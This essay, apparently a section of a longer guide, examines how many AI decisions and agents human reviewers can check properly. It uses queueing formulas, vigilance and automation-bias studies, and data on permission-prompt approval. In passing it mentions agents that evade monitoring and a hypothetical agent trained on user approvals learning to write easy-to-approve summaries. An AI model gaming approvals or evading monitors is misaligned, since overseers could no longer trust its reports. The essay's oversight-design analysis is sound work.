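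The office must plan with the mean time per case. Suppose ten typical cases take 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 13 and 30 minutes. The median is 8 minutes, but the total is 100, so the mean is 10. At 600 cases a day, planning with the median would understate the work by a fifth, at 4,800 minutes instead of 6,000. The gap can be much larger. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), the median reading time without AI was 6.0 seconds and the mean was 28.0 seconds.

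One false record can distort the mean. The breast-scan study recorded one reading of 10,003 seconds, nearly three hours, in a group whose median was 115 seconds. The reader may have taken a break. The office should investigate each very long case and remove the interruptions, but keep the cases that really took that long.

### How nuclear plants test whether there is enough time

Nuclear regulators have an established method for comparing the time a task requires with the time available. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. US rules later required plants to separate such systems or protect them with fire barriers. Some plants instead relied on staff to go to a valve or switch and operate it by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator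 Manual Actions* (2007), known as NUREG-1852, explains how to judge whether staff could complete these actions in time.

In this guidance, an action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and one success in three attempts is enough to show that. It is reliable if different crews can complete it dependably under varying conditions. The benefits office's standard of catching 80% of errors month after month is closer to reliability.

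The time available runs from the first sign that someone must act to the moment harm occurs if nobody does. The time required starts at the same point and includes the time the crew needs to diagnose the problem, fetch procedures and tools, reach the equipment, operate it and confirm that it worked. The plant adds a margin for conditions that a rehearsal cannot reproduce, such as smoke, noise or a slower crew. The time required plus the margin must fit within the time available. In 2004, a panel of experts suggested that the time available should be twice the rehearsed time, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission presents this as an illustration and not a fixed rule.

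The plant also has to demonstrate the action by timing a randomly selected crew as it follows the actual procedures with minimum staffing. The organisers should not choose only recently trained crews, or gather the tools or loosen a stiff valve in advance. If the crew takes too long, the plant can add people or store equipment closer to where they need it. Otherwise it should protect the reactor by other means, unless it can show that its estimate of the time available was too cautious. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment that operators must handle.

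The benefits office should time the whole job, with randomly chosen reviewers using the slow database they use every day. It should not rely on human review until it has seen reviewers do the job successfully. If they fail, it should change the job or find another safeguard.

The comparison needs adapting, because a fire crew acts once in a rare emergency and a benefits reviewer has 60 cases every day. A ten-minute review of one case fits well within the two-day deadline, and the shortage of time appears only when the office adds up all the cases. The office therefore has to test a full day's work, because a walk-through of a single file would show very little.

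Success is also harder to see in the benefits office, because a reviewer who approves a wrong refusal gets no signal of the mistake, while a crew can check whether a valve is open. The office's trial therefore needs known errors, though the nuclear demonstration does not. The factor of two doesn't carry over either, because the panel chose it for fires. At the benefits office, it would mean 20 minutes a case and only 180 reviews a day. The office would do better to base its margin on how much its own reviewers differed and how often they were interrupted.

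### What studies of speed and accuracy have found

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how time pressure affects experts' use of AI suggestions. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. For half the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown. They abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong AI suggestion in about 7% of AI-assisted estimates, with or without the countdown. But those estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The experts' reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate), rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure.

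The increase in reliance was statistically significant. The finding about larger errors is weaker because it rests on 19 cases in each condition. Rosbach and colleagues also note that a countdown differs from the pressure of a long queue, which the benefits reviewers face. Overall, the experts were more accurate with the AI, even under the countdown, than they had been alone without a time limit.

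The patent study that Naito cites, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017), covers longer reviews in everyday work. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through successive promotions, so the decline in scrutiny cannot simply mean that hurried examiners were worse to begin with. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, so even a long review can be too short. Frakes and Wasserman explain that the errors lean towards approval because the office presumes an application is valid unless the examiner finds a reason to reject it. The benefits reviewers have a similar default, but the decisions they approve are refusals.

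The effect of time can also be small. *Computed tomographic colonography* (2019) examined 4,862 bowel scans and found that radiologists who spent longer on scans they judged normal detected more polyps, but a 16% increase in reading time was associated with only a 1% increase in the detection rate. These radiologists averaged 30.5 minutes on such scans, so many may already have had nearly enough time, and the slower ones may have differed in other ways. The benefits office's invented curve is much steeper, with reviewers catching 60% more errors when they have 67% more time. An office whose own trial showed a flat curve would gain little from longer reviews.

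A better tool can make people faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a judgment against a defendant who had not responded. In 204 paired comparisons, an assistant that cited the relevant passages cut the time per requirement by about a quarter and raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that AI assistance reduced the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds and raised the share of aneurysms found from 88% to 97%. With AI, however, inexperienced readers correctly cleared only 66% of healthy patients, down from 81%, though this drop could be due to chance.

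*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new interface helped people find errors in an AI agent's work faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. The benefits office should therefore repeat its trial whenever it changes the reviewers' tools or the AI system, and measure the catch rate as well as the time.

### Time is necessary but not sufficient

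A minimum time per case does not prove that the reviewer examined the case, since they can open a file, do something else and approve the refusal ten minutes later. Even attentive reviewers miss errors. *HANSEL* (2026) tested people who were checking answers from an AI agent that browses the web. When the agent was wrong, they gave the right answer only 60.7% of the time with an ordinary interface and 67.9% with one that highlighted evidence.

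The objection shows only that enough time does not guarantee a proper review. Reviewers still need time to open the documents and compare the claim with them. An auditor can therefore use time stamps to identify reviews that were too short, such as ten seconds spent on a long file, although spending ten minutes would not prove that the reviewer had read it.

The objection does count against forcing reviewers to spend a minimum time on every case. If the office locked the approval button for ten minutes, the ten typical cases would take 123 minutes instead of 100, and the reviewer would spend the extra 23 minutes waiting on easy files. It is better to use the ten-minute average to decide how many cases each person gets, let reviewers divide their time among those cases, and use known errors to check whether they are reading the files.

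## Setting the number of cases and reviewers

Once a timed trial has confirmed the ten-minute average, the benefits office can calculate how many refusals its reviewers can properly check in a day:

cases per day = reviewers × available minutes each × utilisation ceiling / mean review time

Utilisation is the share of reviewers' available time that cases take up, and the ceiling is the highest share the office plans for. If we assume a ceiling of 80%, the ten reviewers can spend 2,880 of their 3,600 minutes a day on cases. That is enough for 288 cases, fewer than half of the 600 that arrive. The earlier quota of 36 cases per reviewer was based on reviewers working on cases every available minute. With the 80% ceiling, it drops to about 29.

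The office can also start with the number of cases and calculate how many reviewers it needs. Reviewing all 600 cases takes 100 hours. At 80% utilisation, that requires 125 reviewer-hours a day. At six hours per reviewer, the office needs 21 reviewers instead of ten.

The office needs 21 reviewers at work, so if each is away one working day in ten, it must employ 24. The number needed also depends heavily on the review time. If the trial underestimated the average by two minutes and the true figure were 12, the office would need 25 reviewers at work and would be four short.

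### Why reviewers need spare time

A queue forms even when reviewers have enough time on average, because cases come in bunches and vary in length. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save those minutes for the three cases that arrive at eleven. If cases arrived at even intervals and each took exactly ten minutes, a reviewer could be busy all day without any case having to wait.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for one reviewer, where u is utilisation:

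mean wait = u / (1 − u) × mean review time

At 80% utilisation, u / (1 − u) is 4, so a case waits 40 minutes on average before a ten-minute review begins. At 95%, the ratio is 19 and the average wait is 190 minutes. The wait grows without limit as utilisation approaches 100%. Cases wait much less when reviewers share one queue, because each case goes to whoever is free first.

| Utilisation | Mean wait, one reviewer | Mean wait, ten reviewers sharing a queue |
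|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 17 minutes |

These figures assume that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, that reviewers take them in order, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The ten typical cases used earlier, which took between 4 and 30 minutes, vary less than that. For those cases and a single reviewer, a more general version of the formula gives a mean wait of about 30 minutes at 80% utilisation and 143 minutes at 95%. If the system delivered all 600 cases at nine in the morning, the formula would not apply and most cases would wait for hours.

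Waiting time is a weak reason for the benefits office to set a ceiling as low as 80%. Its ten reviewers can share a queue and have two days for each case, so a 17-minute wait would do no harm. The reason is much stronger when someone, such as a passenger in a driverless taxi stopped in traffic, needs an answer in seconds or minutes.

The office has better reasons for a ceiling, because people need breaks and time to ask colleagues about hard cases. Recommendations for medical laboratories in CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, call for at least two 15-minute breaks in a four-hour shift of screening slides. That leaves at most 3.5 hours of screening, or 87.5% of the shift, before any allowance for unusually difficult days.

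A review team needs spare capacity to cover absences. Seventeen reviewers could handle 600 cases a day at 98% utilisation. If one were ill, the other 16 would leave 24 cases unreviewed. Once back at full strength, the team would have only 120 spare minutes a day, so it would need two days to clear the backlog. A team of 21 could lose a reviewer without creating a backlog, and at full strength it could review up to 756 cases a day.

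The formula also assumes that reviewers never speed up. Someone who sees 40 cases waiting will probably hurry, which keeps the queue short but leads to more missed errors. An office that monitors only its backlog would not notice this, so it should also record how often busy days push the average review below ten minutes, and lower the ceiling if this happens regularly. The 80% is a starting assumption that the office can adjust.

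### Who sets the target

Managers often express workload as cases per hour. This target determines how long a review can take and therefore how many errors reviewers catch. On the invented curve from the timed trial, raising the target from six cases per hour of reviewing to eight would cut the average review to 7.5 minutes and the catch rate from 80% to 65%. Reported productivity would rise by a third, but about three more people a day would wrongly go without a benefit.

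Whoever is accountable for wrong refusals should therefore set the target. Someone accountable for the backlog has a reason to raise it whenever the queue grows, and will seldom hear about the errors that follow. The head of operations can propose a change, but the proposal should state the catch rate the office expects afterwards. Writing the target as a maximum also helps, because a reviewer who has to complete at least 29 cases a day has a reason to hurry through the last few.

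The office should decide in advance which events will make it recalculate, such as a new version of the AI model or a surge in volume. Even a version that makes fewer errors should prompt a recalculation, because the errors that disappear may be the obvious ones and reviewers may catch fewer than 80% of those that remain. The office should not raise anyone's quota until it has repeated its trial. For volume, it might recalculate when arrivals exceed 700 a day for three days in a row, since 700 a day would put 21 reviewers at 93% utilisation.

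A higher error rate is easier to overlook because it doesn't make anyone busier. Suppose the number of cases stayed the same but the share of wrong recommendations doubled to 6%, or 36 a day. Reviewers who still caught 80% would miss seven a day instead of about four. To bring that back to four, they would have to catch 90%, which on the invented curve takes 13 minutes a case and 28 reviewers.

### The US limit on slides

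Some regulators limit workload by rule. A US federal rule, still in force, covers cytotechnologists, the laboratory specialists who examine slides of cells, such as Pap tests, for signs of cancer. The professional society ASCT (2012) quotes it as requiring that the number of slides an individual examines "in each 24-hour period does not exceed 100 slides". Under the rule, this limit is an "absolute maximum" and "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

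A limit of 100 slides in an eight-hour day leaves 4.8 minutes for each. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine at most 50, so a laboratory cannot fit a full day's slides into a short shift. Taking a second job does not raise a screener's limit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (1992) requires cytotechnologists to document how many slides they examined for all employers in each 24-hour period and how many hours they spent on them. Inspectors check these records and have cited a laboratory that had no procedures for keeping them.

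Many screeners have a lower limit than 100. A technical supervisor must set each screener's limit based on their performance and reassess it at least every six months. As part of judging performance, the supervisor must arrange a second look at 10% of the cases the screener found negative. The benefits office could likewise recheck 10% of the refusals each reviewer approved and give fewer cases to reviewers who miss too many errors.

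Automation made it harder to count slides. Some laboratories use imaging devices that pick out fields of view, the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such device in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day, and a rival device received a limit of 170 five years later. These limits included the slides that a person went on to examine in full, although those take far longer.

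According to CAP Today, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees laboratories, now recommends weighting the slides. A slide counts as 0.5 if the screener looks only at the fields of view, 1.0 if the screener examines the whole slide by hand, and 1.5 if the screener does both. The weighted total may not exceed 100, so a screener can reach 200 slides only if none needs a full examination. If 30% of the slides also need a full examination, the average slide counts as 0.8 and the limit is 125.

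There is little direct evidence that 100 is the right number, and professionals and regulators have proposed quite different ones. The recommendations in CAP Today would limit a laboratory's average to 70 weighted slides a day. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed revisions in August that would allow at most 80 gynaecological slides per 24 hours, over a workday of at least eight hours. ASCT, by contrast, pointed out that the rule predates automated screening and asked for the flexibility to incorporate new technology.

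The objection is partly right, since a fixed limit goes out of date when the tools improve. But a laboratory that wants a higher limit could show that its screeners still find the same share of abnormal slides at the higher load. The cap is most useful for protecting screeners from an employer who would otherwise demand 200 slides. Individual limits and second looks matter more for quality, because someone who stays under the cap by examining 99 slides may still examine them poorly.

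The benefits office could weight cases in the same way, but it would have to derive the weights from its own timed trial. If it counted a simple claim as half a case and a claim with many documents as one and a half, a reviewer who happened to get all the long claims would reach the quota after fewer cases.

### Remote staff for driverless taxis

China has regulated the number of machines per person. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) let fully autonomous taxis run with nobody from the operator on board, but only in designated areas and with the city government's approval. The operator must then have at least one remote safety officer for every three taxis. Less automated taxis, and all buses, need a person on board. Operators must also promptly give their officers more training whenever they update the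 driving system, the kind of trigger the benefits office needs.

It is unclear whether the ratio still applies. The guidelines are a trial version, and the American research centre that translated them had seen no final version by October 2025. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* reports that the requirement has since loosened. It also attributes the ratio partly to worries about taxi drivers losing their jobs. If so, the ratio was not based on safety alone.

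American companies operate with far fewer people. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for its fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). That is about 14 times as many vehicles per person as China's rule allows, but the jobs differ. Chinese safety officers must be able to take control of the vehicle in an emergency. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo told a US senator its remote staff do not drive. Some of them can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at two miles an hour, but that had happened only in training. The 3,000 vehicles are also the whole fleet, and not all of them will be on the road at once.

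Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often the cars need help and for how long. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, and 70 people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so there are about 34 rides per hour of an agent's time. If, hypothetically, one ride in ten needed two minutes of help, the agents would be busy 11% of the time. If every ride needed that much help, each agent would have 68 minutes of work per hour, and cars would be left waiting.

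The companies have not published how often people intervene, so nobody outside them can tell whether their ratios leave enough spare time, or whether China's 1:3 is stricter than it needs to be. Senator Markey's office sent seven operators 14 questions in February 2026, including one about this frequency. All seven replied, but none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

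### How many agents one person can supervise

Research on controlling several robots has a formula, known as *fan-out*, that uses exactly these missing quantities:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it when it needs attention. Together they determine the fan-out, which is the number of robots, or AI agents, that one person can oversee. Suppose an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's time. While it runs, the person can attend to four others for five minutes each, so the fan-out is 20 / 5 + 1 = 5. That leaves the person no spare time. At 80% utilisation, the limit is four agents.

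Even the figure of four holds only if the person can switch between agents instantly. If it takes a minute to remember what each agent was doing, the interaction time is six minutes and the fan-out falls to about 4.3, or three whole agents at 80%. The formula also holds only if agents need help one at a time. When three need help at once, two have to wait. This may do little harm if they pause safely, but an agent that carries on without an answer is running unsupervised.

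The interaction time has to be the time a proper check takes. If someone approves each piece of work after a ten-second glance, the formula gives a fan-out of 121, but the person wouldn't be usefully supervising any of those agents. A more capable agent doesn't necessarily raise the fan-out. One that runs for an hour instead of 20 minutes probably produces more to check, and if the check takes 15 minutes instead of five, the fan-out is still five.

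The number of agents each person oversees is a design decision, like the number of cases per reviewer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene as a malfunction of the whole system, and lists it alongside agents that evade monitoring.

### What supervising agents looks like at Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic has published some of the few figures on how much work it takes to supervise AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour of human work. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that this count includes the work of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, so it does not mean each person had six agents running at once. The figure also assumes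 that every employee works 40 hours a week.

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an agent was waiting for a person about 80% of the time in these sessions. Fan-out implies that employees had started more agents than they could attend to. That may have been sensible, since an idle agent costs little. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

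The agents also gave people little help in deciding which agent to attend to first. One engineer compared them to children who complain just as urgently about wanting a juice box opened as about a cut finger. Hochstein attributes this to the agents not having a good model of what the engineer is doing and when an interruption is justified. A person with five such agents has to open every request to find the one that matters, which adds to the interaction time.

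Managing the agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", rose from 10% of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The dates come from Fortin (2026), *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*. The share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%.

The 22% is a share of sessions, which can be short or long, not the share of working time that people spend checking agents. Park reports that an automated classifier estimated it from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, and summaries that short leave plenty of room for error. Meta-work includes planning and reviewing for other agents and building monitoring dashboards, but also writing reusable instructions and documenting how to work. The figure leaves out time engineers spend reading an agent's code without opening a chat. The true share of time spent on checking could therefore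 be higher or lower than 22%.

The study also estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents write, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results for one week of output: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the output. Much of it may not need reading, but somebody has to decide which parts do, and a proper check takes more than reading.

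Park reports that code written by agents was no more likely to be deleted or reversed later than code that the same people wrote themselves in the same month and the same part of the codebase. This is reassuring about the quality of the agents' work, but it is weak evidence about how overload affects quality, because both kinds of code came from the same busy people. The comparison also misses mistakes that nobody had found yet. Anthropic was studying itself, released only aggregated figures, and tripled in size within the year, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results or easily separate the effect of the agents from that of rapid growth.

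A more direct measure may come from AI companies' own reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that these companies report how well they oversee their agents' actions, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. The figures would show whether the oversight is feasible only if they included how many actions each person had to check and how long a proper check took.

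## Keeping reviewers attentive

With 21 reviewers instead of ten, the invented benefits office has time to review all 600 refusals properly. But its reviewers may still catch a smaller share of wrong refusals than the 80% they caught in the timed trial, because having enough time doesn't keep people alert. A reviewer who checks 29 cases a day will see about one wrong refusal, perhaps late in the afternoon after two dozen correct ones.

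### Watching for a long time

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar screens. In experiments he published from 1948, people watching or listening for brief, occasional signals missed more of them after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

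People can miss more signals because they become worse at telling signals from the background, or because they become more reluctant to report doubtful ones. A review of 42 studies found the first cause in most conditions, but critics reply that this result can be a statistical artefact when people raise very few false alarms. Klein and Feltmate report that growing reluctance is typical when events come slowly, and that a declining ability to tell signals from the background matters more when events come fast.

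Both too little and too much work can therefore do harm. A person who monitors AI agents that need help twice a day may be slow to notice the one event that matters, despite seeming to have plenty of spare capacity. Adding agents until that person is always busy would give them too much work.

The half-hour figure is more relevant to someone watching a live log or a moving vehicle than to a benefits reviewer. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay visible, and a benefits file stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Reviewers can still get tired, but the office would have to measure how soon.

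### Looking for something rare

Visual search experiments are closer to the benefits reviewers' work. In these experiments, a person looks for a target in an image that stays visible until they move on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes this difference from vigilance tasks. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In their artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

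Later studies also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game missed 8% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap could be because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like.

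Experts also miss more when what they're looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that expert readers missed 12% of cancers when cancers were common in the set, and 30% of the same cancers when they were as rare as in ordinary clinical work. Since the cancers were the same, they can't have been harder to see in the clinic.

Judging by these studies, the extra errors in the timed trial could make its catch rate much higher than the rate in everyday work. Suppose the trial's reviewers missed 20% of wrong refusals when every third file contained one. If their miss rate rose by a factor of 2.5 in everyday work, as the mammogram readers' did, they would miss 50%. The office would have doubled its staff and still caught only nine errors a day, the same as with six-minute reviews. Nobody has measured this effect for benefit files, which is one more reason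 to mix trial cases into ordinary work.

Trying harder probably won't solve this. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have little voluntary control over how they search for rare things. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies in the laboratory. Having two people search together didn't help, and neither did forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also raised false alarms, which could mean more wrong reversals at the benefits office.

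Some misses are slips, made when a reviewer who has answered "nothing here" many times in a row gives that answer again too quickly. A button that lets reviewers take back their last approval would be a simple precaution.

### When the system improves

If errors are harder to catch when they are rare, making the AI more accurate also makes its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose a new version of the benefits system cuts wrong refusals from 3% to 1%, or from 18 a day to six. A reviewer with 29 cases a day would see a wrong refusal about once every three and a half days.

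| Wrong refusals a day (invented) | Catch rate | Wrong refusals missed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 80% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 6 | 40% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 30% | 4.2 |

If the catch rate fell to 40%, the better system would leave as many people wrongly refused as the old one. A fall that large may be unlikely, but the office can't assume that a threefold improvement in the AI means the same improvement for claimants. This is another reason to repeat the timed trial after an update.

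A more accurate system is still usually worth having. Without reviewers, the old version would wrongly refuse 18 people a day and the new one six. But it would be a mistake to also assume that reviewers will catch the new version's errors at the old rate.

### Following the machine's answer

Reviewers also see the system's answer, which exposes them to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

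| Radiologists | Correct ratings otherwise | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The experiment used simulated advice, so the figures don't show how many errors the radiologists would accept from a system they use every day.

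The effect can be much smaller. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people judged X-ray images before they saw the AI's feedback and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. Forming their own view first may have helped people resist bad advice, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show this.

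### The heart-sound trial

In a trial reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They told the physicians that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy over four stages of ten recordings each, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

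Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened, gave their own answer, and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Researchers call a step like answering first *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think about the case before they can rely on the AI.

In the first stage, the physicians were right 81.5% of the time, less often than the AI. In the second and third stages, they did better than the AI, which was right 60% and 50% of the time, but worse than physicians without its help. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, they were right 58.3% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%, since half the recordings were normal.

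Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last stage, the physicians who did so were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the answer first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so the trial does not show that cognitive forcing is harmful.

The physicians' first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so in the last stage physicians must often have replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one. But their confidence in those first answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of it.

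Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked specifically about changes, 18 reported it.

The trial has several limits. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience did not affect the results. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. The stages always came in the same order, and an AI that goes from 90% to 0% within 40 cases is unusual. In the last stage, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra warning sign, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the wrong advice.

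The result is still a reason not to rely on individual reviewers to notice that a system is deteriorating. If the benefits system's error rate doubled to 6%, a reviewer who caught 80% of errors would find about seven a week instead of three or four, and might think it was just a bad week. Across the office, corrections would rise from about 14 a day to 29, which a manager could see within days. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers monitor for malfunctions, since they can track changes across many patients.

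### Approving out of habit

People who receive many similar requests may start approving them without reading them. The approval rate for Claude Code's prompts was 97%, compared with an earlier figure of 93% that *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites. In that paper's survey of software practitioners, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee said it was impossible to go through them all.

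A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are inattentive. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects only the dangerous ones approves 99.9% of requests, while a user who never reads them approves 100%. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything automatically. But they may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they found a danger, so the rejection rate for plans and the approval rate for requests can't be directly compared as measures of attentiveness.

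A better test of reviewers' attention is whether they reject a request they should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. They rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one such command, so these two rates come from different people, and the difference could partly reflect who had long sessions.

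Fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought habits from their own work, failed to understand the commands, or cared little about a test environment that wasn't theirs. Anthropic also used the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check by default. The study is good evidence that approval prompts can fail badly, but weaker evidence of how often professionals approve dangerous commands on their own systems.

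In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully can therefore still approve the commands an agent runs while writing it without checking them closely.

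Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Awareness may not be the cause, since heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more requests, but the association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. All these answers are self-reported.

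Some requests are also hard to assess however attentive the user is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports the paper analysed, 80 involved users who had approved actions automatically, and 31 involved prompts that did not tell the user enough.

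### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that the damage goes beyond temporary fatigue, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of automation*. When a machine does most of a job, the human operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, but must still take over in the hardest cases.

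They argue that AI agents make this worse. A user has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions, checking its claims and anticipating what could go wrong. Users respond by taking shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Over time they do less of the underlying work and lose the knowledge they need to catch mistakes. People who learn a task with an agent may never acquire that knowledge.

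Mitchell and colleagues add that training could reinforce the problem. Suppose a company treats users' approvals as evidence of good work and trains its agent on them. A tired user might approve a confident summary without checking it, and the agent would learn to write summaries that are easy to approve. The researchers present this as a risk, not as something they have observed.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent waits for permission to act. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but argue that explanations are of little use to someone too tired to read them, and that no interface can fix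 a badly organised working day.

Their evidence is stronger for lapses of attention than for lasting loss of skill. They cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but these findings don't show that those people became worse at finding errors. In the heart-sound trial, physicians lost confidence in their own judgment over 40 cases, but their unassisted judgment stayed as accurate as before. Skills would presumably take months to fade, so a single session can't show whether they do.

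Fatigue and loss of skill need different remedies. A break can help a tired reviewer, but one who has forgotten how to assess a claim needs practice.

### Setting up the working day

The benefits office can turn this research into settings, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Setting | What the benefits office does (invented) | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous review | At most an hour at a time | Judgement, informed by laboratory trials of a different task |
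| Breaks | Ten minutes between sessions | Laboratory trials, and practice in slide screening |
| Rotation | Reviewers regularly switch to other work | Judgement |
| Parallel tasks | None during a review session | Research on automation, and official guidance |
| Requests | Only decisions where a "no" would matter | Usage data and surveys, but no trial |
| Practice without the AI | Half a day every two weeks | Judgement |

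*Continuous review.* Mackworth's half hour would be a sensible starting limit for someone watching for brief signals. The one-hour limit for files that stay on the screen is a guess. The office could check it by comparing the share of errors reviewers catch early and late in a session, and shorten the sessions if that share falls.

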